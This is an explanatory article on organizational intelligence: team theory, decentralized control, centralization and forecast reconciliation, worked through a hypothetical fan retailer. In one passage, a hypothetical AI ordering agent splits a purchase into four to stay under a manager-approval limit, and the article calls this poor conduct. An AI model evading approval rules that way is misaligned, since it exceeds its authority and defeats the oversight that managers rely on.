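# Organizational intelligence: how organizations coordinate and govern many AI and human decision systems

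## What organizational intelligence means

Organizational intelligence is an organization's ability to turn the information its people and machines hold into decisions that serve its goals. Research on it draws on organization theory, economics, forecasting research and, more recently, experiments with AI agents. It has become a practical matter because many organizations now rely on employees, forecasting models and AI software together to make decisions, and each can work well on its own while the combined decisions make little sense.

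For example, an imaginary retailer with forty stores has 12,000 electric fans in stock. A head-office model forecasts sales of 10,000 fans for the coming week. The store managers' forecasts add up to 13,000, partly because managers are criticized for running out of fans in a hot week but not for having a few left over. The retailer's pricing software uses the head-office forecast, calculates a surplus of 2,000 fans, and cuts the price by 15%. Its stock-ordering agent uses the store forecasts, calculates a shortage of 1,000, and buys more. The staffing manager plans hours from the head-office forecast. Each decision is reasonable given the forecast behind it, but the discount brings in more customers than the staff can serve, and the retailer sells off fans as surplus while paying a supplier to replace them.

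A *decision system* is any person, group, model or software agent that produces a forecast, a recommendation or an action for the organization. The head-office model, the store managers, the pricing software, the ordering agent and the staffing manager are all decision systems. The narrower term *AI agent* means an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or send messages. The ordering agent is an AI agent because it looks up stock counts, writes to suppliers about delivery dates and places orders, while the head-office model only outputs a number. If the retailer also put agents in charge of prices and staff schedules, it would have a *multi-agent system*, which is several AI agents working on a shared task or in a shared environment. It might then add an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects or checks their results.

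The gap of 3,000 fans between the two sales forecasts is a failure of *coherence*, which means that forecasts, judgments or decisions are consistent with one another. Forecasters close such gaps by *forecast reconciliation*, adjusting separately made forecasts until they satisfy known constraints, in this case that store sales add up to total sales. Other problems take longer to appear. If the ordering agent treats sales in the discount week as the new normal, it will order too much, and the wholesaler may mistake that order for a surge in demand and order even more from the factory. This growth in the variability of orders as they pass from the customer back through a supply chain is called the *bullwhip effect*.

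If the retailer buys a second forecasting model to check the first, and both learned from the same past summers, they will tend to miss the same unusual one. Errors that several decision systems tend to make on the same cases are *correlated errors*, and they make a second opinion less useful than it seems. Somebody also needs the power to cancel a bad order. *Decision rights* are the rules on who may decide, approve, stop or reverse an action. *Escalation* is passing a case to a person or system with more knowledge or authority, for instance when an order exceeds a set sum.

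### From intelligence staffs to AI agents

The phrase "organizational intelligence" dates from 1967, when the American sociologist Harold Wilensky made it the title of a book. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 1* (2010), a blogger's reading notes on the book, quotes his definition of intelligence as "information - questions, insights, hypotheses, evidence - relevant to policy". Wilensky therefore mostly meant the material that reaches a decision-maker, as in "military intelligence". The notes distinguish this from three other senses of the word: expertise, the specialist function that acquires and distributes intelligence, and a strategic capability that lets an organization operate in volatile surroundings. Current writers on AI mostly mean the strategic capability.

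Wilensky expected large organizations to staff the intelligence function with "contact men" who dealt with the outside world, specialists in internal communication, and "facts and figures men" who built analytic models. He thought the model-builders were most valuable where managers saw their environment as regular and predictable. The blogger finds this trust in rational models dated, which seems fair, though the retailer's head-office forecast comes directly from it. Wilensky's account of failure has held up better. He argued that hierarchy encourages people to hide bad news and to undervalue what subordinates know. One of his cases was Pearl Harbor, where junior officers saw and understood warning signs that never reached the Army and Navy chiefs.

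A separate line of thought treats the organization as an information processor. Herbert Simon argued that because a person can attend to and work out only so much, an organization has to break large decisions into pieces that people can handle. He and James March built a theory of organizations on this idea in 1958. Jay Galbraith turned it into a design principle in the 1970s, arguing that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must process while doing it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) extends the tradition to groups of AI agents, which also divide work and coordinate interdependent parts.

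Liu warns, however, that human organizations are more than information processors. They also depend on employment, trust, status and moral responsibility. AI agents bring none of these and rely instead on prompts, memory, permissions and records of past steps. In the fan example, a staffing manager who doubts a forecast may worry about being blamed and telephone someone, while the ordering agent will query a forecast only if its instructions, tools and checks lead it to.

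In the management literature, the phrase came to describe the organization more than the information. Halal's *Organizational intelligence* (2002) offered it as a measurable framework for the cognitive functioning of organizations. The most direct application to AI agents is *Organizational Intelligence: Governing Agentic AI at the Level of the Organization*, a paper posted to the open research repository Zenodo on 19 June 2026. It defines organizational intelligence as a capability of the whole system that emerges when AI agents work within a complex organization's constraints. Under governance conditions, this capability can drive the organization's reflection and evolution. It joins people, roles, processes, data, permissions and accountability with agents that perceive, remember, plan, act, verify and learn. This definition is narrower than the general sense of the term, because a retailer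 without AI agents would have no organizational intelligence.

*Organizational Intelligence* models the capability as three nested loops: operational, reflective and evolution. If these words have their ordinary meanings, the retailer's operational loop would be its weekly forecasting, pricing, ordering and staffing. In the reflective loop, people and agents would compare results with forecasts and find that the discount and the purchase worked against each other. The evolution loop would change the arrangement, for example by giving the ordering agent a calendar of planned discounts or requiring approval for the pricing software's price cuts. Since a bad change to the arrangement affects every later week, rather than just one as a bad order does, it makes sense that the paper attaches governance conditions to evolution and that the upper levels of its L0–L5 maturity model require stronger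 controls as well as broader autonomy.

Other writers use the phrase, or something close to it, for other things:

- *From Autonomous Agents to Integrated Systems, A New Paradigm* (2025) proposes "Orchestrated Distributed Intelligence", meaning AI components that work as one coordinated system instead of as isolated agents.
- In *Building the Loop* (2026), "Artificial Organisational Intelligence" is an organization's capacity to make its knowledge, including its unwritten know-how, legible and governable.
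- Kimura, in *The Organizational Intelligence Loop*, studies how trust, informal influence and the flow of knowledge shape a firm's adoption of AI.
- Cutter, in a consulting text, names six connected capabilities and a list of symptoms of their failure, among them guesswork, oscillation, and the search for data to justify a decision already made.

Software vendors use the term even more loosely. HiBob, which sells human-resources software, says that organizational intelligence "starts with trusted people context". Lyzr, which sells AI agents, uses the term Organizational General Intelligence for a "shared intelligence layer" that is supposed to connect every part of a company. Architecture & Governance's *Organizational Intelligence™* prints the phrase with a trademark sign. A promise to raise a company's organizational intelligence means little unless the seller names something the buyer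 can measure.

### Accuracy, coherence and fidelity to goals

An organization may want at least three separate things from its decision systems: accuracy, coherence and fidelity to goals. Accuracy is closeness to the facts. If head office forecasts that its forty stores will sell F fans in a week and they sell Y, the error is |F − Y|, which nobody knows until the week is over. Coherence is how well the outputs fit together. If the stores' own forecasts add up to S, coherence requires F = S, which anyone can check before the week's sales begin. Likewise, the order, the price and the staff schedule should all be compatible with one plan. Fidelity to goals is the extent to which decisions serve what the organization wants and stay within its rules.

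Incoherence is evidence of inaccuracy, because two different forecasts of the same total can't both be right. If F and S are the forecasts and Y is actual sales, then |F − S| ≤ |F − Y| + |S − Y|. With forecasts of 10,000 and 13,000, the two errors must add up to at least 3,000 fans, whatever the weather. But forecasts that agree can still be wrong by any amount. Suppose the retailer makes everyone work from 10,000. The store forecasts now sum to the total, the order and the schedule fit it, and everyone is pursuing the retailer's aims. If it then rains all week and the stores sell 6,000, the forecast is 4,000 fans too high, even though the plan was coherent and faithful to those aims.

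Coherence can also fail when forecasts are accurate but describe different situations. Suppose a retailer's stores would sell 10,000 fans in a week at full price and 12,000 at a discount. The ordering agent forecasts full-price sales exactly and stocks 10,000 fans, while the pricing software forecasts discount sales exactly and cuts the price. Both systems are working toward the retailer's goal of profitable sales, but the stores run out with 2,000 buyers unserved. The inequality doesn't detect this failure because it assumes two forecasts of the same quantity, and these forecasts are of sales at different prices, only one of which can apply that week.

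Fidelity can fail even when every system works from 12,000, the stores sell exactly that, and price, stock and staffing all fit. Suppose the ordering agent got the fans in time by splitting one large purchase into four, each below the sum that needs a manager's approval. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to recognize and respond to the organizational conditions around its work from its *conduct*, which is whether its actions keep to the organization's rules and norms. The ordering agent has the ability, since it handled the approval rule well enough to get around it, but its conduct is poor. The paper adds that agents may become better at navigating organizations without becoming reliable in how they use that skill.

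Fidelity is probably the hardest of these properties to check. Accuracy can be checked against sales figures, and much of coherence by addition, but testing fidelity requires a statement of what the organization wants, and its members may not agree on one. The retailer's marketing department may want volume while its finance department wants margin. An agent that perfectly serves one department's goal will seem to the other to lack fidelity, unless someone with the authority to do so has chosen between the goals.

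### Whether the term adds anything

A skeptic could say, with good support, that all of this is coordination or knowledge management under a grander name. TechTarget's *Enterprise AI is becoming a coordination problem* describes the retailer's problem, in which individually useful AI tools duplicate work or produce conflicting results, without the term "organizational intelligence". McBreen, Silson and Bedford (2022), in *Organizational Intelligence and Knowledge Analytics*, treat the subject in a book series on working methods for knowledge management. Halal presented his framework as broader than knowledge management, but he hoped it would give insight into the effective use of knowledge. *Organizational Intelligence* acknowledges that the term has a long history and calls its own contribution a synthesis, "not a priority claim".

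The objection succeeds as a complaint about novelty, but the term is better defended as a way to identify what to assess. *Organizational Intelligence* argues that companies should assess and control AI agents across the whole organization instead of one model or one task at a time, because a capable model does not by itself have information about local conventions, the limits of anyone's authority or the history of a task. An auditor who tested the retailer's decision systems one at a time could pass all of them and miss the loss, which appears only when someone examines the week as a whole.

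*Relic* (2026) makes the claim more exact by specifying where a capability resides. A model has some capability of its own, and an agent adds tools, memory and a loop in which it acts. A temporary team may do things that its members could not do alone. *Relic* defines organizational capability as what stays in shared structure and can affect later work independently of the private histories of the members who created it. The retailer could test for this by replacing its ordering agent with a different vendor's product and checking whether the company still avoids buying fans in the week it discounts them. The lesson will survive the change if it is in a shared calendar or a written rule, but not if it was only in the old agent's memory.

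*Rethinking artificial intelligence from an entity to an organizing capability*, in the Journal of Management Studies, similarly argues that people in an organization create AI capability together. It attributes the failure of many AI projects partly to managers who treat AI as a product to install.

Coordination and knowledge management each leave something out, too. A company can coordinate flawlessly around a bad forecast, and it can have all the knowledge it needs while its ordering agent exceeds the approval limit. The older labels therefore only partly cover the subject. The main weakness in the case for a new label is the lack of measurement. *Relic* lists organization-level evaluation in its research agenda as a possible topic for further study.

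### How far firms have deployed AI agents

Large companies are moving toward the retailer's position faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. At organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organization was scaling AI agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

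The numbers are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the share of survey respondents who reported scaling agents in each: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 8% in marketing and sales, and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. An agent that orders stock, like the one in the fan example, is still unusual. These figures also rely on people's reports about their employers. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of the respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion, and cautions against reading the survey's figures on AI use as a count of all firms or proof of deployment across a whole enterprise.

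The survey also found a gap between individual and organizational gains. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity and 50% say it helps them make better decisions, but only 37% attribute any of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. This gap would be expected if individual gains are lost where one person's work connects to another's. The roughly 6% of respondents whose companies see large returns are consistent with that explanation, since these companies tend to redesign whole workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. But the survey cannot rule out other explanations. People may overrate their own productivity, and operating costs may offset part of the gain. About 20% of respondents said these costs had already constrained their organization's use of AI.

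## Dividing information and decisions among many decision-makers

Work can go wrong where one person's job meets another's even when everyone is competent and wants the same thing. *Team theory*, a branch of economics, studies this case. In it, a *team* is a group of decision-makers who share one goal but see different information and choose separate actions. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, offered the theory as a first step toward a scientific treatment of organizations, starting from a deliberately simple form. Radner and Marschak (1955) took up the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that a statistics journal published in 1962.

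The shared goal is a strong assumption. Groves and Radner looked for rules that would maximize a team's expected output, and set aside what would motivate people to follow those rules. In a paper of his own, Groves warned that employees far down a hierarchy may pursue different aims, especially if their leaders can't monitor them. The store managers in the fan example forecast high to avoid criticism, so they are not a team in this sense. But assuming a shared goal makes it possible to calculate how much an organization loses from divided information alone, a loss that no bonus scheme could recover.

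### A worked example with two units

An *information structure* specifies what each member sees before acting. A *decision rule* specifies what a member will do in response to each thing it might see. A set of rules has *person-by-person optimality* if no member could lower the expected loss by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. The best set of rules always meets this condition, but worse sets sometimes meet it too.

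Suppose two units of a company see signals x1 and x2, which measure how far local demand is above or below normal. They choose actions a1 and a2 to minimize

(a1 − x1)² + (a2 − x2)² + c(a1 − a2)²

The first two terms penalize each unit for departing from its own conditions. The third, weighted by c, penalizes the units for differing from each other. Here c = 1. The signals are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so x1² and x2² each average 1 and x1x2 averages 0.

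If each unit ignores the other, it sets its action equal to its signal. The first two terms are then zero, and the loss is (x1 − x2)², which averages 2.

The units can do better without communicating. If unit 2's action averages m, unit 1 minimizes its expected loss by choosing a1 = (x1 + m)/2. The same logic applies to unit 2, so each unit's average action is half the other's, and both averages must be 0. The units therefore choose a1 = x1/2 and a2 = x2/2. The first two terms of the loss now average 1/4 each and the third averages 1/2, for an expected loss of 1.

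If the units share both signals, they can minimize the loss for each pair of values by choosing a1 = (2x1 + x2)/3 and a2 = (x1 + 2x2)/3. Each action then differs from its unit's own signal by a third of the gap between x1 and x2, and the two actions differ from each other by the same amount. The loss is 3 × (x1 − x2)²/9, which averages 2/3.

Communication therefore reduces the expected loss by 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 per decision, and the units should use it only if it costs less than that. Moving from the original arrangement to full sharing saves 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, but three-quarters of that saving comes from better rules, which need no messages. If unit 2 learns x1 but unit 1 never learns x2, the best rules give an expected loss of 5/6, halfway between their losses with no communication and with full sharing.

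For any c, the three losses are 2c, 2c/(1 + c) and 2c/(1 + 2c). Communication is worth very little when the units barely affect each other:

| Weight on agreement (c) | Each ignores the other | Best rules, no communication | Both signals shared | Value of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 1.82 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

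### When individually good rules are jointly good

The no-communication rules came from checking one unit at a time, but Radner proved in 1962 that no coordinated change to both would do better. His theorem covers *static* teams, in which nobody's action affects what anyone else sees, as *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) explains. If the cost function is also smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped), only one set of rules is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule, and that set is the best joint rule. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that the theorem also needs a technical condition that fails in some applications, and that later work relaxed it.

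Smoothness matters because a team whose loss is convex but not smooth can get stuck at a poor decision that no member can improve alone. Suppose two departments face the loss (a1 − 1)² + (a2 − 1)² + 2|a1 − a2| and both currently choose 0, for a loss of 2. If one department moves by a small amount d toward 1, the loss rises to 2 + d², so neither has a reason to move alone. If both moved to 1, the loss would be 0. Companies get stuck this way on an old file format or product code, and more accurate information won't help because someone has to move both departments at once.

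Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026) point out in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* that a team generally does not minimize its loss when each member separately makes its best guess at the ideal action. In the two-unit example with c = 1, the ideal action for unit 1 is (2x1 + x2)/3, and its best guess from x1 alone is 2x1/3. If both units act on such guesses, the expected loss is 10/9, compared with 1 when they react less strongly. Each unit's guess is as accurate as it can be, but it doesn't account for the loss that its variation causes the other unit.

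Moeller and Krishnamachari mainly ask how useful a complete view is once it is out of date. They compare members who see only their own current reading with members who all work from one complete but outdated snapshot. Because the signals drift, the best prediction of a signal after a time t keeps only a fraction e^(−t/T) of its last known deviation from the average, where T is the *coherence time*. In the two-unit example with c = 1, their result implies that the snapshot is worse than the local readings once it is older than 0.14T. If T is a week, that is about one day, so the units would do worse with a head-office dashboard whose figures are always two days old than with their own current numbers. With c = 10, the snapshot would remain better until it was about six days old, because agreement between the units matters more.

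How widely a decision-maker should look also depends on the decision. Moeller and Krishnamachari simulated a ring of 64 nodes and varied only how far away the conditions relevant to each decision lay. As that reach grew from 0.7 links to 6, the best distance for a node to look rose from one link to five. This suggests that a retailer's pricing and staffing systems may need different dashboards even if they use data from the same stores.

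### Thompson's three kinds of dependence

In the two-unit example, a single number, c, represents the whole relationship between the units. The sociologist James Thompson described such relationships more concretely in *Organizations in Action* (1967) and matched each type with a form of coordination.

Units have *pooled* dependence when they work separately but contribute to a common result and draw on common resources. The retailer's forty stores, for example, rarely hand anything to one another, but all of them suffer if one damages the brand or uses up the shared budget. Thompson thought standard rules, such as one method of counting stock for every store, were enough to coordinate such units.

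*Sequential* dependence arises when one unit's output is another's input, as when the warehouse can unpack only what the ordering agent has bought. The units then need a plan or schedule that fixes who delivers what and when. With *reciprocal* dependence, each unit's output is an input to the other. This calls for *mutual adjustment*, in which the units exchange information and revise their decisions as they work. Because mutual adjustment takes the most effort of any form of coordination, Thompson expected organizations to put reciprocally dependent units close together.

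The classification helps in choosing a remedy for the retailer's fan problem. If the pricing software sets its discounts a month ahead, the ordering agent depends on it sequentially, and a shared discount calendar is enough. If the software also cuts prices whenever stock piles up, each system keeps changing the conditions the other faces. A calendar will then be out of date as soon as the next delivery arrives, so the two systems need a way to set price and quantity together.

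*Harder Than the Task* argues that the pattern of dependencies matters more than the number of people involved. In one example, an employee must work out colleagues' official service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts could be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, and the files of a consultant and a benefits administrator. Some of these sources may conflict or be confidential, and because the deadline is close, it matters whom the employee asks first.

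### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Radner's theorem no longer applies when one member's action changes what another sees. Hans Witsenhausen built a small problem of this kind in 1968. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes it as follows. The starting number is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A first controller sees the number exactly and may shift it, with a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. A second controller must estimate the shifted number from a reading that includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, with a penalty equal to the squared error.

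The problem has squared penalties and bell-curve noise. In simpler settings, such as the two-unit example, these make a linear rule like "halve your signal" optimal. Witsenhausen showed that nonlinear rules can do better here. The first controller's shift also works as a signal, and a linear rule sends that signal poorly.

*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives the total penalties for the standard case, in which σ = 5 and k = 0.2. Under the best linear rules, the first controller does almost nothing, and almost all of the 0.959 total comes from the second controller's error. Witsenhausen's rule moves every starting number to +5 or −5. The second controller can easily tell these apart through the noise, so its error almost disappears and the total falls to 0.404. Other researchers later used a computer to find a rule that lowers the total to 0.167,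 with a third of the penalty for shifting and slightly more error.

A staffing manager who sees only a rough average of recent till prices has the same problem as the second controller. The manager can't tell a small promotion from noise if the pricing software can choose any discount from 0 to 30%, but can work out which price the software chose if it uses only three widely spaced ones. Having fewer prices fits local demand less well but may lower the total cost.

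Linear rules are sometimes optimal, and Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when they stop being so. If σ is 1/2 or less, linear rules are optimal for every value of k. For larger σ, every optimal first rule is nonlinear when k is below a threshold, which rises toward 2 as σ grows. No formula from a very broad family of well-behaved functions can express such a nonlinear rule exactly, though an approximation may still perform well. The proof dates from October 2026, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

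Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty remains even when the controllers have a separate communication channel, and that nonlinear rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor in several variants of the problem. The difficulty disappears if the second controller receives everything the first one saw, because it can then work out the shift itself. Control theorists call an information structure *partially nested* when anyone whose information depends on another member's action also has that member's information. For an organization, this means sending the inputs to a decision along with the decision.

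### Why good joint rules are hard to compute

Repeated decisions add a further problem, because a planner has to give each agent a rule that covers every sequence of observations it might see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, analyze tasks such as two robots pushing a box together. Each robot has its own sensors, and stopping to communicate takes time away from pushing. In a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, the state of the world changes by chance and in response to the agents' actions, each agent sees only its own observations, and all of them earn one common reward.

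If each of two agents sees one of two possible observations at each step and picks one of two actions, there are 16,384 pairs of such rules for a three-step task and about 4.6 billion billion for a five-step one. A single agent with partial information also has a huge number of rules to choose from, but it can summarize its whole history as one estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that this shortcut is not generally available to a group. Each agent also has to allow for what the others may have seen and how they will respond to it.

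Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem, which has a fixed number of steps, is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, where the work may double with each small addition to the problem. So no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Fast exact methods do exist when one agent sees the whole state.

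The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees a different square of a grid and has to name a tile for it without consulting the other. They avoid a penalty only if their tiles could belong to one valid pattern. To avoid the penalty every time, they must have agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the entire grid. A task of only 120 steps can specify two squares in a grid about a billion squares wide.

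This result applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and real organizations usually settle for rules that are good enough. They can also make the problem easier by changing the work. If agents' actions don't affect one another's conditions or observations, and their combined observations reveal the full state, the problem becomes NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). That is still hard in general, but much less so. Even a single round of decisions can be difficult. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general one-shot team problem NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

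### Central planning and local knowledge

Putting one person or system in charge of every decision would avoid these problems if it could know everything that the separate decision-makers know, but Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that it could not. He was writing about whole economies, where much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together items that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

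Hayek did not think local knowledge was enough, however, because the man on the spot also has to fit his decisions to events elsewhere. Hayek thought prices gave him most of the information he needed to do this. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's argument is weaker inside a firm. He assumed that only individuals knew how much their own aims mattered to them, whereas a firm can set a common goal. Employees who accept that goal have less reason to distort their reports, and headquarters can ask them for facts directly instead of inferring them from prices. Communication has also become much easier. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's argument further by turning local know-how into data that a company can transfer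 and by letting headquarters process far more of it.

The model compares firms in which headquarters controls the assets with firms in which local managers do. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, while a manager working alone could achieve a share α of the original value. With two managers and fully transferable knowledge, central control is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. With more managers, the condition depends on how many units headquarters can handle. For forty similar stores and α = 0.2, a λ above about 1.2 is enough if headquarters can process all forty, and a λ above about 4.8 is enough if it can process only ten. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central control might also be better at lower values of λ.

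Retailers were centralizing long before generative AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used software to tell its stores when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. These examples show that central control can work where products and tasks are standardized, but not that it would work as well for a repair service or a hospital. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decisions to keep an advantage when cases are rare, when the relevant cues are hard to record, or when the center would reply too late.

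Central control may also reduce the supply of local knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a café manager who owns the shop and its ovens gains more from learning the neighborhood's tastes than one who runs them for a franchiser. If headquarters takes over her decisions, within a few years she may have stopped learning the things it wanted to collect.

Information can also move from headquarters to local managers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, such as how to market its products and run its supply chain, is held at headquarters, while its outlets' routines are already in a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that once required a large company. A retailer could likewise send the head-office forecast to its store managers and let them decide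 what to order. Each manager would then have both the company-wide forecast, even if it was a day old, and current local knowledge, such as that a nearby road had closed that morning.

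## Making separate forecasts agree

A store manager who knows that a nearby road has closed will expect lower sales than head office does. Disagreements like this are normal because different people make forecasts for different purposes. Regional teams often forecast their own regions while a central office forecasts the whole, and even a single team may use different data and methods for each series (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*).

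Forecasts can add up to the wrong total even when each one is the best by its own error measure. Suppose each of 100 products sells one unit on 40% of days and nothing on the others. Forecasting 0 for each product gives the smallest average absolute error, but the forecasts then sum to 0 while the store sells about 40 units a day. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall in *The Nixtlaverse* when they ran five forecasting models on daily sales from ten Walmart stores. NHITS, a neural network, had the lowest average scaled error per product, but its forecasts for the last test period added up to only 70% of actual sales. It was trained to minimize absolute error, which would explain the shortfall, though they didn't retrain it to check.

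Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020) emphasize in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* that forecasts also have to agree across time. If a retailer's buyers order from weekly forecasts that add up to 10% more than the annual forecast in the finance department's budget, the company will commit to stock it hasn't arranged to pay for.

### The summing matrix

Forecast reconciliation starts from the most detailed series, here the sales of individual stores, and treats every other series as a sum of them. For a company with two stores, let b be the column of store sales and y the column of all three quantities: the company total, store 1 and store 2. Then

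y = Sb

The *summing matrix* S has a row for each quantity and a column for each store. Its rows are (1, 1) for the total, (1, 0) for store 1 and (0, 1) for store 2. Forecasts are coherent if multiplying S by some pair of store figures produces all of them. If head office forecasts total sales of 100 while the stores forecast 60 and 50, the forecasts are incoherent, because multiplying S by (60, 50) gives a total of 110.

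Most reconciliation methods calculate new store forecasts as Pŷ, where ŷ is the column of original forecasts and P is a matrix of weights. Multiplying the result by S gives a full set of forecasts, SPŷ, which always add up. The methods differ only in their choice of P.

*Bottom-up* reconciliation keeps the store forecasts and replaces head office's figure with their sum, 110. *Top-down* reconciliation keeps head office's 100 and divides it among the stores, for instance by their past shares of sales. A *middle-out* method starts with forecasts at an intermediate level, such as regions, then adds them to get the total and divides them to get the store forecasts. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, explain that bottom-up keeps all the local detail but usually forecasts large totals poorly, because detailed data are noisy. Top-down loses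 local detail, such as the manager's knowledge of the closed road.

### Minimum-trace reconciliation

*Minimum-trace reconciliation*, or MinT, uses every forecast and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Shanika Wickramasuriya and colleagues published it in 2019. Its weights are

P = (S′Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹S′Σ⁻¹

S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse. Σ is the covariance matrix of the original forecasts' errors. Its diagonal entries are the error variances, which are larger for less reliable forecasts, and its other entries measure how much pairs of errors vary together. The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. MinT minimizes the trace of the reconciled forecasts' error covariance matrix, and this trace is the sum of their expected squared errors.

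The method assumes that the original forecasts are unbiased, or right on average. It also uses only matrices for which PS is the identity matrix, so forecasts that already add up stay the same. The top-down method doesn't meet this condition. With past shares of 55% and 45%, it would change forecasts of 100, 70 and 30 to 100, 55 and 45, even though the original forecasts already add up.

If the three forecasts' errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, store 1's new forecast is a third of head office's figure, plus two-thirds of its own, minus a third of store 2's, which gives (100 + 120 − 50)/3 = 56.67. Swapping the stores' roles gives (100 − 60 + 100)/3 = 46.67 for store 2, and the new total is 103.33. The stores' original forecasts added up to 10 more than head office's, and each of the three forecasts has moved by a third of that gap.

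Now suppose the variance of head office's error is four times that of each store's. The variances add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so head office's forecast moves by four-sixths of the gap and each store's forecast by one-sixth.

| Method | Total | Store 1 | Store 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Bottom-up | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| Top-down, past shares of 55% and 45% | 100 | 55 | 45 |
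| MinT, equal variances | 103.33 | 56.67 | 46.67 |
| MinT, head-office variance four times each store's | 106.67 | 58.33 | 48.33 |

With uncorrelated errors, each forecast moves in proportion to its error variance, so the least reliable one moves most. But if the variances are equal and the stores' errors have a correlation of 0.5, MinT gives 102.5 for head office and 56.25 and 46.25 for the stores. The stores' forecasts now move further than head office's because their errors tend to add up instead of canceling, which makes their sum less reliable.

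### Reconciliation as a weighted average

These adjustments can be hard to explain to the people who have to act on them. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one store changes because of forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions. Even in the two-store example, store 1's manager might ask why a higher forecast at store 2 lowers the one for store 1.

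The company has two forecasts for store 1. The direct forecast is 60, and the indirect one is head office's total minus store 2's forecast, or 100 − 50 = 50. If the errors in the three original forecasts are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the indirect forecast has an error variance of 2 because it combines two errors, so it gets half the weight of the direct one. Two-thirds of 60 plus one-third of 50 is 56.67, the MinT result. If head office's variance is 4 instead, the indirect forecast's variance is 5, and the weights of five-sixths and one-sixth give 58.33.

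In August 2026, Li and colleagues proved that this works for any such hierarchy. MinT is the same as optimally averaging forecasts for each of the most detailed series separately, using a formula that Bates and Granger published in 1969 for combining several forecasts of one quantity. Each average includes the direct forecast and one indirect forecast for every total or subtotal in the hierarchy. A company can therefore calculate each store's weights separately, and it loses no accuracy if it knows Σ.

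A manager can understand an average of two forecasts, but the explanation becomes hard to follow in a large company. The Walmart data have 12,350 totals and subtotals, so each product in each store would have 12,351 candidate forecasts.

### What reconciliation does to accuracy

When forecast errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, MinT chooses the coherent forecasts closest to the original ones. Because actual sales always add up, this can never increase the total squared error. Suppose actual sales are 100, with 55 at store 1 and 45 at store 2. Reconciliation reduces the total squared error from 50 to 16.7. But head office's forecast of the company total, which was exactly right, is now 3.33 too high, so reconciliation leaves anyone who needs only that total with a worse forecast.

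Sprangers and colleagues tested reconciliation on the M5 data, a public set of Walmart sales with 42,840 series at twelve levels, from single products in single stores up to the company total. They made forecasts with both AutoETS, which fits each series separately, and LightGBM, which learns one set of decision trees from many series. The largest gap between the forecast for a total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts was 1,051 units with AutoETS and 18,071 with LightGBM. The table gives the *mean absolute scaled error*, where lower is better. It is a forecast's average error divided by that of a simple rule that repeats past sales.

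| Forecasts | AutoETS, all series | AutoETS, total | LightGBM, all series | LightGBM, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.031 | 0.653 | 1.476 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 0.677 | 1.653 | 1.723 |
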